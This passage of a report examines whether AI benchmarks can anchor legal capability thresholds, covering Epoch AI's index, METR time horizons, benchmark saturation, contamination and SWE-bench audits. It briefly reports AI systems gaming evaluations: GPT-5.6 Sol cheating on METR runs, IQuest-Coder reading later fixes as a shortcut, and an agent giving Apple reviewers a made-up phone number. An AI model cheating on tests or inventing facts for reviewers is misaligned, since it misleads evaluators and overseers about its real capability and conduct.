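A legal threshold needs stable values, but the index's values can change later for several reasons, most commonly because of new data. The program estimates all the numbers together, so Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody retests that model. The estimated difficulty of a new test is especially likely to change. Hardly any model does well on a new test at first, and the paper suggests that its method overestimates the test's difficulty as a result. Suppose a model scored 10% on a new test with a slope of 0.2. The formula places the model 11 points below the test's difficulty. If stronger models later take the test and its estimated difficulty falls from 165 to 160, the same 10% implies an ability of 149 instead of 154. The model's other scores would reduce the change in its overall value.

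Changing the anchors, which Epoch AI says it may revisit, can also move a model across a legal threshold. The paper puts the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, the October release at 1.97, and OpenAI's o1 at 2.28. With GPT-5 set at 150, o1 gets 141 if the June release is set at 130, but 139 if the October release is set at 130 instead. A legal threshold of 140 would cover o1 in the first case and exempt it in the second, even though every test result is the same.

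The fitting method can also change. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced that Epoch AI was adopting a statistical approach that yields a range of plausible values for each model. This gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, but it also requires new decisions, including how to treat perfect scores. The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so Epoch AI's program replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.21, 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that this choice affects the published values. Again, a model's other scores limit the effect, but the strongest models, which are the ones a regulator cares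 about, have the most perfect scores.

Even without any revision, the published ranges are wide enough to cause trouble. These are Epoch AI's values for three models, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

If the law set a threshold at 145, o1 would be below it and o3 above it with reasonable confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro is below the threshold on the best estimate, but its interval extends more than two points above it, so its developer or a critic could dispute the decision on whether to regulate it, whichever way it went.

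A law could avoid some of this by freezing the index. The regulator would keep the tests' difficulties and slopes as estimated on a certain date, and estimate only each new model's ability from its scores on those tests. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and get the same answer. This works only while new models still fail a fair share of the frozen tasks. After that, the regulator has to add harder tests and link them to the old ones, so the values again depend on new estimates.

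Alternatively, the law could refer to a model instead of a number and cover any model at least as capable as GPT-5. Moving the anchors would then make no difference, but changing the benchmarks or the fitting method could still alter which models score above GPT-5. The principal-component score proposed for the EU has the same weakness, because its weights also depend on the models and tests in the sample.

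### A scale measured in hours

These difficulties would matter less if ability had a natural unit. METR's time horizon comes closest to one. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty b. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

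Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 for each doubling of task length. It would then succeed at 73% of half-hour tasks, 27% of two-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. A user who needs an 80% success rate could rely on it only for tasks of up to about 23 minutes. A horizon therefore means little without the success rate it refers to.

A time horizon is more useful to a lawmaker than an index value because a court can understand "tasks that take a skilled person eight hours", while an index value of 150 is meaningless without a list of other models to compare it with. Testing a new model also doesn't change the time horizons of older ones, because METR fits a separate curve for each model.

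The two scales largely agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a conversion from ability to horizon, and tested it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. Individual benchmarks usually predicted the horizon less well, with a median of 62% across the 18 with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon every time. That result is surprising for a programming test and rests on few models, but it is another reason not to treat two measures of similar work as interchangeable.

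Human time is a natural unit, but the result still depends on which tasks are chosen. An eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't imply that a model can do half of all eight-hour jobs, because many jobs look nothing like those tasks. Two tasks that take a person equally long may also differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

METR has few very long tasks, with only 5 of its 228 taking 16 hours or longer. One extra success on those five raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and for a model that can do most of them, the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data. A few doubtful runs can therefore change the estimate greatly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

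The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At five index points per doubling, that is about 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A statute with a 40-hour limit would cover or exempt GPT-5.6 Sol depending on the scoring rule, which most legislators would not have thought to specify.

### What survives is the order

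Perhaps regulators should give up on a common scale. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a new book on benchmarks, and his colleagues argue that rankings of models carry over from one test to another better than scores do. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

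The logistic model offers a possible explanation for this. In the earlier example, a model with ability 1 beat a model with ability 0 by 7 points on the easy test and by almost 25 on the harder one, but it came first both times. If a single ability determines the scores, the models rank in the same order on every test with a positive slope. Changing the anchors or stretching the scale doesn't affect that order.

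However, the argument depends on its assumption about a single ability. When models specialise, as Claude and Gemini models do, they can rank differently on a coding test than on an image test. Chance also affects the order. The paper's ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four to five months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. Models this close are likely to change places from test to test. A ranking is much more trustworthy when it separates the leading group from models that are a year or two behind.

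Some legal questions require only a ranking of models. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a comparison between models, so a regulator could use rankings from several tests to identify the leaders and decide which models to examine first. Consistently high rankings would also be good evidence against a developer's claim that its new model was well behind the frontier.

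But some model always ranks first, whether all the models are harmless or all of them are dangerous, and a ranking can't show whether the leader is slightly ahead or has just acquired an ability that none of the others has. A ranking is also a poor basis for ending a duty, because a model can fall in rank without becoming less dangerous. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record index value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. GPT-5 has lost its place near the top since its release in August 2025, but people can still use it to do any harm they could have done with it then.

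A rule that covers every model ranked above a fixed reference model would avoid this last problem, since a model that had once beaten the reference would stay covered. But the regulator would have to choose a reference model whose abilities are just high enough to cause concern, and it couldn't identify that model from a ranking. The regulator would also need permanent access to the reference model, because each new benchmark requires a new comparison and developers regularly withdraw old models.

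## How benchmarks saturate and why it happens quickly

Many benchmarks stop separating the best models within two years of release, so a regulator that compares new models with old ones needs new tests often. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists five popular tests that got successors within the past two years, including SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI, and reports that the successors are already approaching saturation.

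### What counts as saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest that models can reach on it and so close together that chance could explain the differences. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. This may happen because all current models share a weakness or because the test is too noisy to tell them apart.

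A test can become useful again after scores on it have stagnated. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, on which models made little progress until developers changed how they built the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on these puzzles by July 2026, so scores can't rise much further.

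Saturation also differs from reaching human level. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes a test of answering questions about images, on which the best system scored 84.3% and people scored about 80%. That still left better systems almost 16 points to gain. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the following year.

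On some tests, the scoring rule caps scores at human level. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number a good human player needed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that a model gets no extra credit for beating the human. In ARC Prize's September tests, GPT-6 Astra needed on average about half as many actions per level as the median player. A model that needed only a quarter as many would score no higher on those levels.

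### An index of saturation

To measure how tightly the leaders cluster, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

S = exp(−R²)

If all five leaders have the same score, R is 0 and the saturation index S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. The paper calls saturation "very low" when S is below 0.01, "low" up to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" above that.

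In an ordinary standard error, m would be the number of items, n. The paper uses √n instead because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With n, the largest tests would have almost no chance error, so even trivial gaps would count as clear separation.

Using √n instead of n can move S from "low" to "very high". Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test of 198 items and the fifth best scores 91%. With √n, about 14, the standard error of the gap is 9.9 points, R is 0.30 and S is 0.91, or "very high". With the full 198, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.14 and S is 0.28, or "low". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the study's top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The first and fifth are only five problems apart, but replacing √n with n lowers S from 0.92 to 0.14.

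The labels also understate saturation. R has to reach 1.96 to separate two scores at 95% confidence, and at that point S is only 0.02. So on most tests labelled "low", the gap between first and fifth place could be due to chance, at least with the chance error the paper assumes.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their label when they used n instead of √n, and 48.3% kept it when they compared the leader with the third-best model instead of the fifth. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring label. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 with the original ranking in both cases. The index is therefore a fair guide to which of two tests is more saturated, but if every test labelled "high" were retired, the choice of exponent would heavily affect which tests those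 were.

The index also leaves out the second condition for saturation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an S of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%. The paper itself describes this as stagnation.

### What the study found

The 60 benchmarks are all text-based. Most came from 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between 2022 and 2025, and the team chose tests that appeared in at least five of them. The team found high saturation in 15 benchmarks and very high saturation in another 14. That total, nearly half of the 60, is rough because it would change with the exponent and includes stagnated tests such as LiveBench.

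In a statistical model that included many benchmark properties, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the effect of size follows from the formula, because a larger n reduces the standard error and therefore S. If the test in the example had 100 times as many items, its S would fall from 0.91 to 0.40 without any change in the scores.

Many benchmarks saturate within two years of release, and the effect of age is weak. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

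The comparison may understate the effect of age, since developers drop old tests from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MATH-500 or MMLU, a broad exam on which several leading models have passed 90%. It warns that a developer may also omit a test because of cost or strategy, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

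Akhtar and colleagues expected private test questions to delay saturation, since models can't memorise questions they haven't seen. They found no detectable difference between public and private benchmarks, but only 4 of the 60 were private. Each of those four accounts for 25 percentage points of the private group's saturation rate, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It does show that keeping questions private doesn't always prevent saturation. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, which also uses private puzzles, have since passed 90%.

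Benchmarks with written answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Having experts write the items was the most promising design choice, because those benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. One of the paper's examples was ARC-AGI. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on its first version and 90.4% on its second.

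### How long recent tests have lasted

The table shows how quickly scores have risen on four tests that their designers made deliberately hard.

| Benchmark | Best scores | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025), 97.6% (September 2026) | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, annual contest | 24.03% (2025), 91.25% (December 2026) | Effectively |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.37% (March 2026), 62.7% (September), 81.2% (December) | No |
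| Humanity's Last Exam | About 38% (snapshot in the 2026 saturation study) | Not at that time |

The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, rose from its launch level to GPT-6 Astra's score in 14 months. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gives the launch score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and reports that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

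The December figures for the ARC tests come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. Contest entries have to run offline, so they are different systems from the commercial models, which had also reached about 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by July. Faisal calls the test effectively saturated and says the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the harness. On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%, so the test still separates these models clearly. With a provider adapter, which lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, so a regulator that used the adapter would already need a new test.

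For Humanity's Last Exam, Akhtar and colleagues report a gap of 11.4 points between first and fifth place and an index of 0.22. Their figures imply a best score of about 38% and a fifth-best of about 26%. The test clearly separated the leading models then, but these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Given how quickly FrontierMath scores rose, they are weak evidence that the test still separates the leading models at the end of 2026.

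### Tests start just above current models

A new benchmark has to be hard, but it can't compare models if they all score zero. Designers therefore tend to set the difficulty slightly above what the best current models can do, so the next generation or two will catch up.

The logistic curve from the previous section shows how long this takes. A model's score rises from 10% to 90% when its ability increases by 4.39/a, where a is the test's slope and 4.39 is twice the natural logarithm of 9. If the best models' ability grows by g a year, the rise takes

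t = 4.39 / (a × g) years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier AI capability grows by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on Epoch AI's public index. At that rate, the best score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 (how steeply scores rise with capability) would go from 10% to 90% in about 19 months. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, it would take a little over four years.

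A designer could delay saturation by making the test harder. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, frontier models reach 90% after almost two years if the best model scores 5% at launch, and after about three years if it scores 0.2%. But 0.2% of a 500-item test is one right answer, so for many months the scores would barely show which model is better. The designer could instead mix very easy and very hard tasks to get a shallow curve like WeirdML's. The test would last longer, but models of different ability would score closer together, so telling them apart would take more items.

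The curve also makes progress look sudden. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary by Alberto, reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose early on from 1.5% to 7.8%. Comparing these scores with later ones shows how points gained differ from growth in the odds, which are the score divided by the percentage points remaining to 100%.

| Model on ARC-AGI-3 | Score | Points gained | Odds multiplied by |
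|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 18.5 | 2.6 |

Astra gained the most points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3-point gain was a bigger improvement when measured by odds. The comparison is approximate because an ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency, not the share of right answers. Still, anyone looking only at the percentages would have seen little progress until July and then a sudden jump.

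General progress doesn't fully explain this speed. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, going from 7.8% to 81.2% would require a gain of about 19 points on Epoch AI's index. At 13 points a year, the frontier should have gained only about 5 between July and December. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper slope, or models improved faster on this kind of task than in general.

The scoring rule makes the curve steeper because it squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for a level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so the scoring rule probably explains only a small part of the steepness.

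### Tasks that can be scored can be trained on

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires clear tasks and automatic scoring, as does a benchmark. Developers use some platforms for both training and evaluation, including Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations.

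Once a benchmark's format is public, a developer can write thousands of similar tasks and train on them without seeing the actual test items. That may be why keeping the questions private offers less protection than one might expect, since it hides the items but not the kind of task. This explanation also fits the link between a benchmark's age and its saturation, because developers have had longer to practise on older formats. Akhtar and colleagues favour it but say their data can't establish the cause.

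Claude Opus 5 may have benefited from training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and it scored almost four times the previous record. The Decoder considers such targeted training plausible, while ARC Prize credits better logical reasoning. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Both explanations could be right, because practice on similar puzzles may improve a model's reasoning about them.

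### Few items remain near the ceiling

As scores rise, fewer questions distinguish the leading models. On a 198-question test, models scoring 94% and 91% are about six questions apart, and only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of which is better.

Once a model misses only a few items, a benchmark can't show further improvement. Suppose one model answers everything correctly and another misses k items. If the two were equally good, each of those k items would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that all of them favour the same model would be 2 × 0.5ᵏ. This is 6.3% for five items and 3.1% for six. At the usual 5% level, even a perfect model can't be distinguished from one that misses five items or fewer.

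Five questions are worth 0.2 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions), 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and almost 12 points on the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4 (43 questions). FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore can't distinguish a model that scores 88% from a perfect one, and it could no longer rank the leading models well before any of them reached 97.6%.

Small tests can also fail to separate models whose scores are well below the maximum. ASCII.jp lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. With 66 tasks, the difference is less than one and a half tasks. The test is far from saturated, but this gap is too small to show which model is better. A shortage of very long tasks similarly limits METR's time horizon estimates.

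More items would help, but hard ones take a lot of work to produce. A designer can easily generate a million sums, whereas a research-level mathematics problem needs one specialist to write it and another to check it. Tests hard enough for the best models therefore tend to be small.

### Faulty answer keys lower the ceiling

A benchmark's real ceiling is often below 100%, because some of its reference answers are wrong or its questions ambiguous. If correct solutions are marked wrong on 8% of the items, a model that has mastered the subject will score about 92%. The best models then converge on about 92%, and anyone who assumes the ceiling is 100% will think they still have room to improve.

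FrontierMath had many errors even though specialists wrote its problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. If each of those errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored more than 58% without repeating the answer key's mistakes. Some errors were probably less serious, but a score of 97.6% on the old version would have been suspicious.

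The correction means that the launch score and the latest score come from different sets of problems, but this can't explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model's 5% at launch would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems.

Such faults are common. Akhtar and colleagues found reports of problems, including mislabelled answers and contamination, for 40 of their 60 benchmarks, and OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct repairs. The 40 benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but the faults may not be the reason. Those benchmarks were also 21 months older on average, which gave people more time to find mistakes in them.

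### When saturation means mastery

Saturation may simply mean that models have learned the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is good news in that case. If every leading model gets a perfect score on a fair test of long division, the models can do long division, and there is no reason to want a harder version.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a saturated test may still work as a coarse filter, although it no longer ranks the leading models reliably. Indian models, for instance, still get their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, and those scores show how close these models are to a level that the leading ones have passed. A law aimed at a fixed level of ability could also keep using a saturated test, provided high scores still reflect ability.

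Testers can check whether a model has mastered a task by giving it new items that need the same skill in an unfamiliar form. Guanghan Ning did this with Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

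In an earlier experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had designed for one ARC-AGI-3 game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill was evidently in the harness.

Testers can also keep the same items and change the test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 falls to 70.3% when the harness stops preserving its reasoning, so its mastery of the games depends on that support. Where the remaining errors fall also matters. Errors scattered across the test may be slips or faults in the answer key, but errors concentrated in one topic mean the model has a gap that the average score hides. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting scores by subskill for this reason.

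Even a model that has truly mastered a benchmark's items may lack the ability the benchmark is named after. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove that a model had general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The test uses games with fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose giving agents a few long, real tasks and having people study the records closely. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some login details were. The researchers also found that it had given Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number, which a pass mark would not have shown. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on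 checking whether Apple had finished its review. A single run like this can show that an agent can do a job, but not how often it would succeed or whether another agent would do better.

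## How developers can raise scores without raising capability

Even on a benchmark that still separates the leading models, a high score may come from something other than ability, though not always because the developer cheated. A company can put test questions into its training data on purpose, or collect them by accident when it downloads large parts of the web. A model may also take a shortcut that nobody taught it, as IQuest-Coder did when it read the fixes in a project's later history. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. Penalties may deter cheating, but they do little to prevent accidents or shortcuts that a model takes by itself during a test.

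### How test questions reach training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmark material can enter training data. The web text that developers gather automatically may include the files of a public benchmark. Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions often repeat a question closely enough to give away its answer. The question-and-answer sets that developers use for fine-tuning may contain material much like the benchmark. Finally, some developers deliberately add test items to the training data to climb a leaderboard.

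A developer can search its training data for exact copies of test questions and delete them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this doesn't end contamination, because paraphrases, discussions of solutions and text generated by other models may still point to the right answer.

Testers can detect contamination by writing new questions that match the old ones in topic and difficulty. Suppose a model can really solve a share p of such questions and has also memorised the answers to a share c of the old ones. Memorised answers only help on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so its expected scores are

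old questions: p + c(1 − p)

new questions: p

If p is 60% and c is 20%, the model scores 68% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with their accuracy on GSM1k, a new matched set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. With 1,000 questions in each set and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so a gap of 8 points is too large to be due to chance. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation contributed to them.

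The leading models showed little or no gap, but this doesn't prove that their training data was clean. A model that can solve 95% of the questions without having memorised them, and has memorised 20% of the old ones, scores 96% on the old set and 95% on the new one. That one-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance on a test of 1,000 questions. Fresh questions therefore reveal contamination best on tests that are hard for the model, where contamination also inflates the score most.

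Testing a model on fresh questions in the same style can also miss some of the inflation in its score. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on reworded duplicates of benchmark items, in roughly the proportions found in real training data. The models also improved on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks, apparently because they had learned something about that benchmark's kind of question. Scores on a fresh set that closely imitates the old one might rise for the same reason, so testers should also check whether a gain carries over to a different test of the same ability.

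### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its bugs and fixes come from public projects that many developers train models on. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI looked for contamination by giving its GPT-5 model each task's description, repair and tests, and having it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three recalled details of at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line repair for the Django login fault from a short piece of the task's description. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another task and its repair from the task's identifier alone.

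GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the material. But OpenAI didn't publish a count of contaminated tasks, so the audit can't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

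The audit also looked for faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
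| Tests check for extra functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions this name, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the original fix corrected three faults in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

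If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so models may have had much less room to improve than that percentage suggested. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 87.1% on 489 of the tasks in CAISI's tests, so even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 8 of the faulty ones, and at least 19 if CAISI's set included all 82.

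This doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 had memorised the answers. A faulty test still accepts correct repairs that happen to match its hidden requirements, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a function's name from the surrounding code. But memory is also a plausible explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this setting had appeared around Django 4.1.

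Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. When a coding task's description leaves out a requirement that the tests check, a model that has seen the original fix has an advantage over an equally capable model that has not. As models solve more of the sound tasks, a growing share of further gains has to come from the faulty ones.

OpenAI's audit examined tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct repairs but could easily miss tests that accept wrong ones. Accepting wrong repairs would raise scores, and code maintainers rejected many of the passing repairs they reviewed for METR.

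### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

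In this audit, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each task, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the whole set). Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI has a commercial interest in how coding tests rank its models, so outside checks are useful. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

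The best models' scores on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Impossible tasks cap the score a model can earn, at 70% if they make up 30% of the benchmark. But some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check only part of the requested change. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and OpenAI's agents in 4.1%. If these tasks are not counted as impossible, the cap is about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents', both slightly below the best score. The commenter's figures put it between 76% and 85%. The 80.3% score is therefore suspicious, but it may partly reflect lucky guesses or tasks that the auditors wrongly considered impossible.

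OpenAI and Anthropic have both published benchmark scores despite knowing about the risk of memorization. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 marked its SWE-bench Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and that Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Picking the best of many variants

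A developer can also inflate a score without contamination by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions. Each measured score equals the true score plus a chance error, so the developer publishes the score with the most favourable error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true score.

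Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular website on which people type in a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site doesn't use a fixed set of tasks, but developers advertise its ratings in the same way as benchmark scores. It calculates the ratings from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that model A beats model B as

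P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 350/√n, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes. A developer who picks the luckiest of several equally good variants gains very roughly that much.

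| Variants tested | Average excess in standard errors | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and the researchers saw none from university laboratories. To measure the effect directly, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

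LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputes much of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary chance. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because chance errors average out only if a developer publishes both results. Publishing only the higher one biases the score upward.

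The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. The study reports inconsistent results from its simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. If the gain comes from luck alone, LMArena's estimate is much more credible than 100 points, which would require a standard error of about 65.

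Real variants also differ in how well they suit the site's voters. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both good candidates for release. They were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the published error ranges are the usual 95% intervals, this gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, LMArena argues that finding the truly better variant is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the variant is better at what users need, but choosing a variant simply because voters prefer its style raises the rating without raising capability.

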